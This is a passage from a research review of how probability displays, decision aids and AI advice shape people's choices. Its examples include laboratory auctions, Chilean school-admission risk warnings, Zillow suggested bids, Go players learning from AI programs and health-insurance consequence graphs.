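| Midpoint between the peaks of two utility curves | 4 | About 107 | 99% |

With the allocation rule, the full calculation takes 17 more steps than the 90% rule and earns 4.5 more coins on average. If a coin is worth a tenth of a cent, the extra work pays less than half a cent, and many people would reasonably skip it. With the utility curves, the seller can read the peaks for costs of 75 and 100 and average them. The account therefore predicts better bids with utility curves, even from people who put in very little effort.

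The count depends on how finely one divides the steps, and multiplying 20 by 0.69 is counted as no harder than reading a number. If multiplication is harder than the other steps, the full calculation is even less attractive than it appears in the table.

### Decision aids that people used to save work

Designers of early computer decision aids expected people to use the extra processing power to analyse problems more deeply and so decide better. Todd and Benbasat (1992), in *The Use of Information in Decision-Making*, observe that experiments had not confirmed this. Their explanation, which is close to the effort–accuracy account, is that people can do less work themselves when a computer takes over part of it.

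*An experimental investigation of the impact of computer based decision aids* (Todd, 1988) reports three experiments in which people thought aloud while choosing. In the first, people chose among five or ten options, with or without a computer aid. The aid changed their strategies but had no significant effect on how much information they processed.

In the second experiment, people had ten or twenty options. Almost everyone with the aid used elimination by aspects. Those without it used a conjunctive strategy, in which a person checks one option at a time against all the cut-offs and takes the first that passes. Unlike weighted adding, neither strategy lets a strong point make up for a weak one. The aid therefore changed which shortcut people used but did not lead them to analyse the options more fully.

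These results could mean that people always prefer shortcuts, or that the aid had not made a fuller analysis easy enough. To find out, Todd changed the aid for the third experiment so that it gave more support for an additive strategy, in which people add up the differences between options, and less for elimination by aspects. People adapted again, and there was some evidence that they would use the additive strategy once the aid made it easy enough.

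An aid should make the better strategy easier than the alternatives, not just easier than it was before. In the auction, seeing the allocation rule means the seller doesn't have to estimate the win probabilities, but this simplifies the 90% rule as much as the full calculation. A utility curve removes the need to multiply, a step that only the full calculation requires.

The third experiment is evidence that an aid can improve people's strategy, but a better strategy does not always lead to a better choice. Weighted adding and elimination by aspects pick different candidates in the example above, but both would pick a candidate who was best in every respect, so switching strategies would not improve the choice in that case.

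In *Evaluating the Impact of DSS, Cognitive Effort, and Incentives on Strategy Selection*, Todd and Benbasat later asked how designers could guide people towards better strategies by changing the effort each strategy takes. Other researchers thought this put too much weight on effort. *The joint effects of effort and quality on decision strategy choice* (2000) argues that making a strategy easier is not enough to make people switch to it.

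### How the form, organisation and order of a display matter

Kleinmuntz and Schkade (1993), in *Information Displays and Decision Processes*, argue that the form, organisation and sequence of displayed information change how much effort people expect each decision strategy to take and how accurate they expect it to be. These changes give people a reason to switch strategies even when the information is the same.

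A display's form is whether the seller sees numbers, words or a picture, such as a column of expected payoffs or a curve with a visible peak. Its organisation is how the information is grouped. A heatmap with one row per cost puts all the bids a seller needs to compare side by side. With a separate chart for each bid, the seller would have to find the same cost on every chart and remember the payoffs.

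The order in which a display lists bids matters most when people stop early. Suppose a seller chooses the first listed bid with an expected payoff of at least 10. If the display lists bids from 90 upwards, the seller stops at 100, which wins 84% of the time. If it lists them from 115 downwards, the seller stops at 110, which wins half the time. The two bids have almost the same expected payoff, but an auction organiser who used them to infer the seller's cost would get quite different estimates.

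People decide whether to use a display based on the effort and accuracy they expect, and their expectations can be wrong. For example, a seller who thinks three curves look complicated may never discover that two readings would be enough.

A designer can also calculate something that people don't need. Hong, Fan and Wang (2026), in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, had about 2,640 people decide which of two customers should receive a promotion. In one problem, the promotion would raise customer A's chance of buying from 10% to 11%, or customer B's from 5% to 10%. Half the participants saw only each customer's chances of buying, while the rest also saw the probability of zero, one or two sales under each option. Everyone made 30 decisions, and the researchers based a bonus on one of them.

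The promotion with the larger increase always produces more sales on average, so anyone can find it by comparing two numbers. Finding it from the outcome probabilities takes about nine steps: four readings, two multiplications, two additions and a comparison. The extra display did not raise the average number of sales, which is what one would expect if it only offered a longer way to reach the same answer.

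Participants used the outcome probabilities even when doing so could not raise their average payoff. When both promotions gave the same increase, people who did not see the probabilities strongly preferred the customer who was already more likely to buy, a choice that makes the number of sales more predictable. People who saw the probabilities had a weaker preference for that customer. An effort–accuracy account in which people care only about average payoff does not explain why they used the probabilities here.

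### What looking was worth in paid experiments

If people weigh effort against reward, they should ignore a display when using it would hardly change their pay. Wu and colleagues converted the value of information in the bus study into real pay. Over 40 decisions, it came to about 4 cents in the museum scenario, 6 in the brunch scenario and 28 in the festival scenario.

That is between 0.1 and 0.7 cents per decision. For someone who values their time at $12 an hour, or a third of a cent per second, the display is worth at most about two seconds per decision, and only a third of a second in the museum scenario. The reward was larger in the fantasy-sports study, where perfect use of the charts was worth 51 cents over 32 decisions, or 1.6 cents each.

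The table compares these incentives with the 35% that Kayongo and colleagues offered in their auctions. The last column describes how much people's responses depended on what the display showed.

| Task | Extra pay for perfect use of the display | Dependence of responses on the display |
|---|---|---|
| Bus, museum | 1.8% | Choices reflected over 61% of the useful information |
| Bus, brunch | 3.1% | Over 80% |
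| Bus, festival | 7.4% | Over 65%, except 47% for the control display |
| Fantasy sports | 30.7% | Decisions scored fairly close to the rational benchmark |
| Auction | 35% | Bids hardly changed with the display |

Weak incentives do not seem to be the main reason people fail to use displays. The bus riders responded to differences between forecasts for very little money, while the bidders hardly responded despite having the largest percentage incentive.

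The percentages are not fully comparable, because Kayongo and colleagues' participants also received base pay, which at the reported hourly rate came to about $4 for someone who took the median time. If the 35% applied only to the bonus, it was a smaller share of participants' total earnings. But the incentives in the bus study were small too, so small bonuses can't easily explain why the two groups behaved so differently.

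A better explanation within the account is that the bus task was easier. A rider who sees a later predicted arrival can plan to be at the stop later. That takes one or two steps and is enough to make the choice depend on the forecast. A seller with the allocation rule has no equally obvious adjustment. The seller may also believe a low bid is already a good strategy, because it usually wins. Participants knew how the bonus worked, but nobody told them how much more they could earn by using the display well.

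The account explains the training auctions less well. People there had a payoff curve for their own cost but earned only 69% of the optimum, even though chance played no part. Finding the peak of the curve took much less work than adding up the scores of job candidates. A larger bonus might reduce inattention, but it would not help a confused participant understand the curve.

### Forecast uncertainty and planners' confidence

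Professionals have reasons to read a display even without a bonus, but they may still find that the extra information isn't worth the effort. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues tested a prototype with 16 staff at one hospital in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026). Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who plan shifts regularly, and four were registered nurses. The software forecast how many nurses each shift would need and how many would be absent.

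Each participant used three versions of the forecast. One showed a single line, another added a band for the 95% prediction interval, and the last also showed how accurate the previous month's forecasts had been. They rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. Average confidence was 5.00 with the line alone, 3.94 with the band, and 4.44 with the band and the past record. Only the difference between the line alone and the band was statistically significant.

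The band did not clearly affect how well people answered questions about which days needed action, when demand would be lowest and when absences would be highest. People's confidence was also not significantly linked to their accuracy on these questions, so designers can't assume that a display that makes planners more confident also helps them read the forecast.

Many planners misread the band, so their lower confidence was not clearly a good response to the forecast's uncertainty. When asked which days were most or least uncertain, they often chose the band's highest or lowest point instead of its widest or narrowest. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed days and wrongly chosen ones, they averaged 0.38 for the least uncertain days and 0.31 for the most uncertain, compared with 0.94 for the days that needed action. A note explaining the band did not prevent these mistakes.

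Some participants also saw no use for the information. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Another said that high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to schedule spare staff. A planner who doesn't see such a use for the band gets no benefit from the effort of reading it.

With only 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a real link between confidence and accuracy. All of them worked at one hospital. The researchers made the intervals by hand and adapted the schedule from a different ward. The version with the past record always came after the other two, so practice may have affected its results. The accuracy questions also tested how well people read the charts. The study doesn't show whether the band would have led to better or worse schedules.

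### Measured effort and inferred effort

Kayongo and colleagues say people bid better with utility curves and heatmaps because these displays take less mental effort. The step counts make this plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the bids and didn't report how long people looked at each display or how hard they found it. Other studies measured effort more directly, but most of them didn't score choices that people made freely.

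| Study | Measure of effort | Measure of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Bettman and colleagues | Time and effort ratings for each decision | Correct use of an assigned strategy |
| Rollwagen and colleagues, advice task | Eye movements | None |
| Hong and colleagues | Time for the whole experiment | Expected number of sales |
| Kayongo and colleagues | Time for the whole experiment | Share of optimal payoff |
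| Wu and colleagues, bus reanalysis | None | Expected payoff |

Todd's recordings of people thinking aloud are useful evidence of which strategies they used, but measure effort only indirectly. *The Effect of Task Demands and Graphical Format on Information Processing Strategies* reports that a graph's format affected decision time and strategy, and that these effects depended on the task. Its findings also suggest that format may have different effects on finding information and evaluating it.

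It seems unlikely that many people with the allocation rule calculated the payoffs of six bids in every auction. The median time for the whole experiment was 13 minutes, which leaves at most 33 seconds for each auction or practice task. Bettman and colleagues' participants took an average of 58 seconds to choose among six options with an assigned strategy. The comparison is rough, because the tasks were very different and theirs required uncovering each number with a mouse.

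Time spent on a display is an ambiguous measure, because a person may look longer out of interest or confusion. Bettman and colleagues found that people took slightly longer on decisions they got wrong, but in the experiments by Oral and colleagues, people who took longer were slightly more accurate. Effort ratings are ambiguous too, since a low rating may mean that the display was clear or that the person barely read it.

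Eye movements show where people look but not how they use the information. In another part of the nurse-scheduling study, participants accepted or declined six suggested changes to a schedule. When the software explained its suggestions, participants spent a larger share of their time looking at the suggestions (a median of 24% instead of 19%) and a smaller share looking at the schedule (64% instead of 71%). They accepted about 4.5 suggestions with or without explanations. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the explanations reassured people and replaced some of their own checking. The explanations may also have given people information they would otherwise have looked for in the schedule.

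Researchers could test the effort explanation in the auction by giving everyone the same display, randomly varying the bonus, and recording how long each person looks at it before bidding. If people had been saving effort, a larger bonus should make them look at the display longer and bid closer to the optimum. If they look longer but still bid just above their cost, they probably misunderstand the display or prefer to win.

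## Displayed chances in school admissions, advertising and games

A family that misjudges its chances in a school lottery may end up without a school place, so it has a much stronger reason to pay attention than a laboratory participant playing for a bonus of a few cents. Estate agents who bid for advertising spend their own money, and professional Go players have years of practice. But outside the laboratory, researchers seldom know what the best decision was, and they often can't control who sees a display.

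### Warning families about risky school applications

In Chile, families rank the schools they want on a national platform, and an algorithm assigns places, using lotteries when a school has too many applicants. Families can list as many schools as they like, and their best strategy is to list them in order of preference, so in theory they don't need to know their chances of admission. Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues (2022), in *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice*, argue that these chances matter anyway, because learning about schools takes work and families stop looking once they expect to get a place.

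In 2020, 48,929 applicants answered a government survey. Those who risked getting no place overestimated their chances by an average of 32 percentage points. The most common reason for not listing more schools, given by 35% of respondents, was that they expected to get into one already on their list.

This overconfidence makes further searching seem less useful than it is. Suppose a family has a 40% risk of getting no place at any school on its list, and could find another acceptable school with a 60% chance of admission. Adding that school would cut the risk to 16%, a drop of 24 points. But a family that overestimates its chance of getting a place by 32 points thinks the risk is only 8%, so it would expect the same school to cut the risk by about 5 points.

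Since 2017, the education ministry has estimated this risk from past data and the applications already submitted. If the risk is at least 30%, a pop-up appears as soon as the family clicks "submit". In this message, the ministry warned families that many others were applying to the same schools and that there weren't enough places, and encouraged them to add schools (Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues, 2021, an earlier version of the paper). Families could still submit the list unchanged.

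Arteaga and colleagues measured the warning's effect by comparing applications just above the 30% cutoff with those just below it, which were similar except for the warning. The warning led 21.6% of families to add schools. Among these families, the risk of getting no place fell by an average of 15.5 percentage points, or 58%. The average reduction for everyone warned near the cutoff, including the majority who changed nothing, was about 3.3 points.

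In a randomised trial covering families further from the cutoff, the ministry sent some families with risky applications an extra, earlier text message. The message led 4.4% of them to add a school, and those who did cut their risk by about 30 percentage points. The comparison group also received warnings, so the trial measures only the effect of an additional one.

Families seem to have responded to the information about risk, not just to the reminder. In other randomised trials, messages that encouraged families to add schools without mentioning risk had no effect. Personal warnings also worked better than warnings about the overall risk. The school district in New Haven, Connecticut, emailed applicants with risky lists a link to a simulator that showed their chances with different lists. Among applicants near the risk cutoff for the email, the warning led 13.8% to lengthen their lists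 and reduce their risk by 42%.

In Chile, 57% of the extra placements were at schools with places to spare, according to the earlier version of the paper. The other placements could have taken places from other families.

### Cutoffs and alerts for college applicants

Selective college programmes in Chile admit students by score, and a programme's cutoff is the score of the last student admitted. In *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale*, Larroucau, Rios and colleagues (2026) tested whether applicants benefit from seeing cutoffs alone or also need advice.

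In 2022, the ministry emailed students who had applied early a link to a personalised website, while they could still change their lists. The main analysis covers the 29,905 students who opened their website. Everyone saw general facts about the programmes they had listed. One randomly chosen group also saw how their scores compared with past cutoffs. Another group saw the cutoffs and alerts, such as a red warning beside any programme where their chance was below 1%. Students in this group whose overall chance of a place was below 99% also saw advice to add safer programmes.

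The table adds the estimated effects to the averages for students who saw no information about their chances.

| Outcome | No information on chances | Cutoffs | Cutoffs and alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their list | 13.5% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Gained a place when the first list would have brought none | 2.8% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Got a more preferred programme than the first list would have brought | 3.3% | 3.6% | 3.9% |

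Showing cutoffs alone led students to change their lists about as often as showing cutoffs with alerts, but did not clearly improve their results. Larroucau and colleagues report that the alerts raised the chance of gaining a place by 44%, or about 12 more students in every 1,000 who would otherwise have had none. The evidence for this is moderate (p ≈ 0.10 after correction for the number of tests). The 0.9-point difference between the two kinds of website could also be due to chance.

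The alerts corrected students' beliefs only slightly. Among surveyed students whose lists needed safer programmes, those who received no information misjudged their overall chance of getting a place by 46 percentage points on average. The alerts reduced this error by about 4 points. Students may therefore have benefited partly from the advice on what to do, without accurately judging their chances.

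The ministry introduced a revised website for all early applicants in 2023. To evaluate it, the researchers sent a WhatsApp message to randomly chosen students, encouraging them to open their website. Among students whose first list would not have earned them a place, the website raised the chance of getting one by about 3.5 percentage points for those who opened it because of the message. The corresponding rate among students who did not receive the message was 6%.

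When many students receive the same help, they may compete for the same places. In a simulation of a wider rollout of the 2022 alerts, the share of unplaced students who gained a place rose by about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 in the experiment. Larroucau and colleagues think the simulation may overstate this competition because it reuses the lists of a limited number of students.

The school and college studies are not fully independent of each other or of the policy. Christopher Neilson, an author of both, founded and runs a company that has contracts with the ministry.

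### Why warnings may work better than auction displays

In the laboratory auctions, bids hardly changed with the display. The school warnings may have worked better partly because a family learns that its own application is risky, whereas an allocation rule is the same for every seller. Many families are also badly wrong about their chances, so they can learn something important from even a rough warning.

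The remedy is also much simpler for families than for sellers. Under Chile's rules, adding an acceptable school to the bottom of a list doesn't reduce a family's chances at the schools above it, so it takes only the effort of finding the school. A seller who raises a bid always gives up some chance of winning. A cautious family therefore has a reason to follow the warning, while a cautious seller has a reason to keep bidding low. The trials support the idea that personal information about risk matters, but they did not test whether having a simple remedy mattered.

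The researchers also measured success differently, by counting places gained rather than how close each list came to the best possible one. If auction researchers counted only sales, the seller who bids 94 would look very successful. Counting places is more reasonable for schools, because most families would much rather have one of their listed schools than none. In the Chilean survey, 69% said they would be satisfied with the last school on their list, and 12% with no placement. Families who received warnings were also no less likely to enrol where the algorithm placed them.

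### Bid simulators and suggested bids

A bid simulator, such as Google's AdWords dashboard, predicts an advertiser's clicks and cost per click at different bids. Suppose each click is worth $2.00 to an advertiser before advertising costs, and the simulator gives the predictions in the first three columns below.

| Bid | Clicks | Cost per click | Total cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 100 | $0.70 | $70.00 | $130.00 |
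| $1.50 | 130 | $1.10 | $143.00 | $117.00 |
| $2.00 | 145 | $1.50 | $217.50 | $72.50 |

All three bids are profitable because the average cost per click is below $2.00. But raising the bid from $1.00 to $1.50 buys 30 more clicks for an extra $73, or about $2.43 each, which is more than the $2.00 each click is worth. An advertiser who looks only at the average cost per click could easily miss this. As with the allocation rule, the advertiser still has to combine the simulator's predictions with the value of winning.

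A platform can avoid this difficulty by suggesting a bid. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos, 2017) examines a trial in which the property website Zillow began auctioning advertising space to local estate agents. Agents entered a monthly budget, and the software suggested the bid that would show their advertisement most often for that money. They could accept the suggestion or choose their own bid.

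New users followed the suggestion in fewer than half of their bid changes, but those who had used the auctions for more than five months followed it in close to 100%. The second figure describes the minority who stayed that long, since users in the six markets studied most closely were active for an average of only 86 days. Users who changed their bids most often adopted the suggestions fastest, while those who changed them least often still did not rely on them fully after five months.

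Jalaly and colleagues also calculated how each agent would have done by always following the suggestion. They measured performance by regret, the difference between what an agent gained and what the best single bid, chosen in hindsight, would have gained. Half of the agents did equally well either way, in some cases because they had followed the suggestions. Another 29% did better with their own bids, and 21% did worse. Ignoring the suggestions therefore cost some agents money, but there is no sign that agents lost much on average.

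The suggestions may have been better than these figures imply, because the researchers had to infer what an advertisement was worth to each agent from the agent's own bids, and they chose the value that made those bids look as good as possible. But agents also had a real chance to beat the software, which ignored the regular differences in traffic between weekdays and weekends.

Jalaly and colleagues think agents ignored the suggestions mainly because they didn't trust them. Agents could reasonably suspect advice from a company that earns money from their bids. They may have used the suggestions more over time because they gradually found the advice sound, or because they lost interest in setting their own bids. Jalaly and colleagues argue that Zillow should have used the suggested bids by default, since agents made no clear overall gain by setting their own.

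### Auctions built around a display

*Dashboard Mechanisms for Online Marketplaces* (2019), by Jason Hartline and colleagues, proposes auctions that depend on bidders using a display well. As Kayongo and colleagues describe it, the platform shows each bidder an allocation rule, as if they faced a single opponent whose bids follow a known distribution. It then assumes each bid is optimal, infers from it how much the bidder values the item, and uses these values to decide who gets what.

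The theory concerns repeat bidders, who have time to learn. But if they bid as poorly as the laboratory sellers did, the platform may choose the wrong winner.

The display must also remain accurate after people act on it. Suppose the seller in the running example sees a chart based on the rival's past bids, which averaged 110. The seller bids 105, expecting to win 69% of the time. If the rival's average has since fallen to 100, that bid wins only 31% of the time, and the seller can expect to earn about 82% of what an up-to-date chart would make possible.

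A seller who bids regularly would soon have reason to doubt the chart, because if it were right, they would win three or fewer of ten auctions only about 1% of the time. Someone who applies to college once can't check the chart this way.

The 2023 college website in Chile had this problem. A new scoring scale had made past cutoffs useless, so the website showed provisional cutoffs based on applications received in the first half of the application period. Students then revised their lists and others applied for the first time, so the final cutoffs could differ. Larroucau and colleagues had wanted to show a forecast range for each cutoff, but the ministry dropped this during negotiations with other institutions. Universities also had to answer questions about the provisional figures without knowing how the ministry had calculated them.

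### Win probabilities in Go

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to control territory. Since 2017, players have been able to study with programs stronger than any human. At each point in a game, the program suggests several moves, gives the win probability for each, and shows how play might continue.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, examined 749,190 opening moves by professional Go players from 2015 to 2019, using a Go program to calculate how far each move fell short of the best available one. Before February 2017, when the first of these programs came out, the average shortfall was 2.47 percentage points of win probability. It then fell by about 0.76 points, or 30.5%. Players are not allowed to use programs during professional matches, so they must have remembered what they had learned.

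The researchers had no data on who used the programs and no group of players without access to them, but the timing of the improvement and several comparisons suggest that the programs contributed. Players under 27, who were probably quicker to adopt the programs, improved more than older players. Players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where interest in the programs was lower. An earlier, much weaker program had no visible effect.

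Choi and colleagues scored moves with a program, so players who copied programs would tend to score well even if the moves did not help them against people. Game results provide a separate check. Younger players' win rate against older players rose from 53.1% in 2015–2016 to 58.5% in 2017–2019.

It is hard to tell whether players learned from the win probabilities or from the suggested moves. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, said he looked at the suggested moves, but also that understanding the win probability of each move was his new way of learning. A sudden drop in win probability shows a player which move was the mistake. Moves that lowered it by at least 10 percentage points became about a third less common.

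Some of the evidence is consistent with players memorising moves. After 2017, younger players' choices came closer to the program's top suggestion than older players' did, and the difference between the groups was smaller when the researchers counted any of the top five suggestions as a match. Younger players' advantage in move quality was also greatest in the opening, where similar positions recur and a memorised move is most useful. Choi and colleagues instead attribute the larger advantage in the opening to greater uncertainty early in the game, when players have the most to learn. Someone who understood the probabilities would also choose the top move more often, so these patterns don't show whether younger players memorised moves or understood the probabilities.

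*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that seeing an AI's moves alone may not have improved human play much, whereas seeing its reasoning seemed to help. This suggests that a bare recommendation is not enough, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the win probabilities, because the programs also show likely continuations. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 and linked better decisions to more novel play, which is hard to explain if players only memorised a fixed set of moves.

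The evidence from video games is more limited. Researchers built a training application for the team battle game Dota 2 that estimates each side's win probability during play and how much actions such as kills change it. In a blind comparison, users rated the advice from a statistically sounder version about four points higher on a ten-point scale. The ratings show that users could tell the versions apart, but not that either version improved their play.

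### Experience and feedback

Frequent users of a display have more chances to learn from it, but they also need to find out how other choices would have turned out.

| User | How often they decide | What they learn afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Family choosing a school | Rarely | Whether and where they got a place |
| College applicant | Usually once or a few times | Whether and where they got a place |
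| Estate agent | Mostly weekly to monthly | The results of the bid they made |
| Professional Go player | Many times in every game | The result, and the program's estimate for each alternative move |

Go players get by far the best feedback. An estate agent who sets a bid sees what that bid achieved, but has to experiment to learn what a different bid would have achieved. This may be one reason agents took months to rely on the suggestions. Bidders in Armantier and Treich's laboratory auctions likewise improved most when they could compare their estimates with the true chances of winning at several different bids.

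Families choosing schools responded to the warnings without any such practice. Arteaga and colleagues found similar effects in places with more and less experience of the admissions system. A family can act on its first warning because it only needs to add another school, whereas a Go player has to learn which of many possible moves is best and then find it in a match without the program's help.

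## Design principles and how well they have been tested

The Chilean school warnings showed each family its own risk, appeared only when that risk was high, and included a suggested remedy. A designer who wants to repeat their success needs to know which of these features matter. The table lists seven principles that researchers have proposed or that follow from their results. Some have evidence from people's choices, others have mainly evidence about how well people read the chances, and a few have only arguments behind them.

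| Principle | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Show the consequences of actions as well as the chances of events | People read the chances but don't combine them with the payoffs | Tested on decisions, mostly favourable |
| 2. Use the person's own costs and stakes | People have to adapt a general display to their own case | Tested on decisions for costs, untested for attitudes to risk |
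| 3. Show probabilities as outcomes to count | People misjudge areas and distances | Favourable in tests of reading, mixed in tests of decisions |
| 4. Mark the threshold at which the best action changes, or recommend an action | People don't know how high a chance justifies acting | Recommendations tested on decisions, with mixed results; marked thresholds argued but untested |
| 5. Train people and show them the payoffs they missed | People repeat the same mistake | Tested on decisions, with mixed results |
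| 6. Make the display worth consulting, or leave it out | People spend effort for almost no gain | Argued but untested |
| 7. Test decisions against a baseline without the display | Designers mistake an easy task for a good display | Argued, and used by some researchers, but its effect on design is untested |

### Show the consequences of actions

Kayongo and colleagues found that sellers bid better when the chart showed expected payoffs instead of win probabilities. *Impact of Consequence Information on Insurance Choice* (Samek and Sydnor, 2020) found large effects in a different setting.

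Insurers usually describe a health plan by features such as its premium and its deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurer starts to contribute. Buyers must work out what they would spend in a healthy year or a bad one. Samek and Sydnor did this for them with a "consequence graph". They divided the possible medical bills into ten equally likely groups and drew a line for each plan showing the premium plus the patient's share of the bills in each group.

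In a laboratory experiment, 201 students chose health plans for a fictional worker, Jamie, and earned $2 for every $1,000 Jamie had left at the end of the year. One plan had a premium of $817 and a deductible of $1,000, and another had a premium of $1,957 and a deductible of $250. The second plan's premium is $1,140 higher, but its lower deductible can save Jamie at most $750, so the first plan is cheaper whatever Jamie's medical bills are. The first plan was also cheaper than the other two plans on the menu. The share of students who chose it was 39% with a table of plan features and 93% with a graph. All the students had already seen the distribution of medical bills, so one with enough skill and patience could have drawn the graph from the table.

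Samek and Sydnor then asked 692 American adults to make ten hypothetical choices, each between a high-deductible plan and a low-deductible one. Everyone saw the plans' features. One group also saw the average total spending under each plan, and another also saw the consequence graph. In the table, the figures for these two groups are the averages for people who saw only the features plus the estimated effects of the added information.

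| Type of choice | Chose high deductible: features only | With average spending | With consequence graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-deductible plan costs less whatever happens | 50% | 65% | 76% |
| High-deductible plan is better for anyone risk averse | 53% | 63% | 77% |
| Either plan could be best, depending on attitude to risk | 27% | 39% | 46% |
| Low-deductible plan is often better for anyone risk averse | 10% | 13% | 19% |

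Showing average spending helped about half as much as showing the graph. Utility curves also show only averages, so auction displays might improve if they showed the range of payoffs too. Showing the whole range also means the designer doesn't have to assume an attitude to risk.

The last row of the table is less encouraging, because the graph led more people to choose a plan that was often worse. The increase came mostly from healthier people, who would have saved little or nothing with the low deductible, and the graph had no effect on those who would have saved more than $500 on average with it. Samek and Sydnor suggest that some people compared the lines at a single point, towards the left or middle, where the plan with the lower premium usually looks better.

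Better individual choices can also cause problems for an insurance market. If healthy people move to high-deductible plans, the other plans are left with sicker members, and their premiums may have to rise. The graph appeared to strengthen this sorting by health, although the estimates were imprecise.

### Use the person's own costs and stakes

In Kayongo and colleagues' training auctions, which involved no chance, sellers who saw a payoff curve for their own cost earned more than sellers who had to interpolate between three other curves. But the researchers never showed sellers their own curve in auctions where the outcome depended on chance, the case that matters most to a designer.

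Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, tested personalised cost estimates outside the laboratory. Older Californians chose among 22 prescription drug plans in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. The software imported each person's prescriptions from medical records and estimated their yearly spending under every plan. A control group received a reminder and links to public resources. People offered the software were more likely than the control group to change plans and to choose one that lowered their spending.

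The trial is good evidence that personal cost estimates can affect real choices, although it tested them together with the rest of the software. But a precise estimate based on someone's own records may look more certain than it is. The software's estimates covered only a person's current drugs, unless the person entered others, so a buyer who needed a new drug the following year could spend much more than predicted.

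Attitudes to risk are harder to include. Samek and Sydnor measured students' risk aversion in the laboratory with a separate choice between gambles. This measure was unrelated to the insurance students chose from the table of features and only weakly related to what they chose with the graph (a correlation of 0.12). A designer who used a short test like this to set someone's display could easily get their preferences wrong.

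### Show probabilities as outcomes to count

Quantile dotplots led to the most accurate estimates in the fantasy-sports experiment. Croissant charts helped people compare distributions drawn at equal heights, but researchers have tested only how well people read them. The results for decisions are less consistent. Bus riders made better decisions with dotplots than with a single predicted time, but some one-sentence forecasts worked about as well, and dotplots did not lead to the least biased hiring decisions.

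Stating probabilities as frequencies, such as "1 in 10", may help mainly when people have to compare risks. In experiments reviewed in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016), frequencies helped people compare and assess medical risks, but frequencies and percentages worked equally well when people made a decision based on a single forecast. In three further experiments on salting roads, Grounds found that people with weaker numerical skills made worse decisions, but seeing a percentage didn't make any group's decisions substantially worse.

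The denominator also affects how people read frequencies. Bhatt and colleagues describe ratio bias, in which 10 in 100 seems larger than 1 in 10, and advise designers to use the same denominator throughout, preferably a power of ten.

A small number of dots can't show a small risk. With 20 dots, a reader can't distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance. If protection is worthwhile when the risk is above 2%, the reader needs to make that distinction, so the designer would have to use many more dots.

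### Mark a threshold or recommend an action

Suppose protection costs C and prevents a loss of L, and the loss would otherwise happen with probability p. Going without protection costs pL on average, so someone indifferent to risk should protect when

pL > C, or p > C ÷ L

If salting a car park costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, salting lowers the average cost when the chance of frost is above 10%. At a 15% chance, salting costs 10 and not salting costs 15 on average. The threshold in the earlier car-park example was 9.1% because the 10-point penalty applied only if no frost came, whereas here the owner pays for the salt either way.

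When protection only reduces the risk, C ÷ L is the smallest reduction in probability that justifies the cost. If salting prevented half of the losses, the owner should salt only when the chance of frost exceeded 20%. In the fantasy-sports decision that Wu and colleagues analysed, C ÷ L is 31.5 percentage points. Adding this to the 50% chance without the new player gives the threshold of 81.5%.

A display could mark the 10% threshold on a probability scale, or the designer could tell the owner to salt. Either approach works only if the designer knows the owner's loss.

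| Loss without salt | Threshold | Best action at an 8% chance | Best action at a 15% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | Don't salt | Don't salt |
| 100 (designer's assumption) | 10% | Don't salt | Salt |
| 200 | 5% | Salt | Salt |

At a 15% chance, an owner who would lose 50 spends 10 on salt to avoid an average loss of 7.5. At an 8% chance, an owner who would lose 200 follows the advice not to salt and loses 16 on average instead of paying 10. The mistake is much more expensive for people with more to lose, and following the same advice costs someone who would lose 1,000 an average of 70 more than salting.

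A designer who knows only that losses range from 50 to 200 can still recommend salting when the probability is above 20% and advise against it below 5%. Between those values, the best action depends on the owner, so the display could give the probability and let owners enter their own costs and losses to find their threshold. A very cautious owner might still reasonably salt below that threshold.

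Researchers have tested recommendations more than marked thresholds. In the power shut-off task in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, participants knew the payments but were not told the best strategy. The Chilean college website added advice along with red warnings at a 1% chance of admission. No experiment described here compares the same probability display with and without a marked threshold.

Advice on its own often fails. In the earlier road-salting experiments that Grounds reviews, people who received explicit advice did no better than people who saw only a forecast temperature. When people received both the advice and the probability of freezing, they made better decisions and took fewer unwise risks. Estate agents also ignored many of Zillow's suggested bids, at least at first.

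One reason may be that good advice often looks wrong afterwards. At a 15% chance of frost, the owner who would lose 100 should salt, but 85% of the time there will be no frost. After several frost-free nights, the owner may stop following the advice. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) studied the effect of false alarms in a road-salting task. According to Grounds, they found that people followed advice more often when they also saw the numerical uncertainty. An owner who knows the chance was 15% has less reason to think the advice was wrong when no frost comes.

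### When advice changes what people value

The Medicare trial shows how advice can influence preferences. Bundorf and colleagues divided the people offered the software into two groups. Both groups saw the plans in the same order, with each plan's estimated cost and official quality rating. One group also saw an expert score and a "recommended" label on the top three plans. The score was calculated only from the cost and the quality rating, so the only thing it added was a judgment about how much cost and quality should each count.

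Plan switching was 10 percentage points higher in the group with recommendations than in the control group, a 36% increase. The response was somewhat smaller in the group with cost information alone. The published version of the study, *How Do Consumers Interact with Digital Expert Advice?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2024), estimates that people with the advice were willing to pay 37% less for an extra star in the quality rating than people with only the information, and 14% less for the most popular brand.

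The advice may have helped people who had been paying too much attention to brands and star ratings, or it may have replaced their own priorities with the designer's. Bundorf and colleagues consider inferring the priorities from similar consumers' choices instead, but object that this would also copy those consumers' mistakes.

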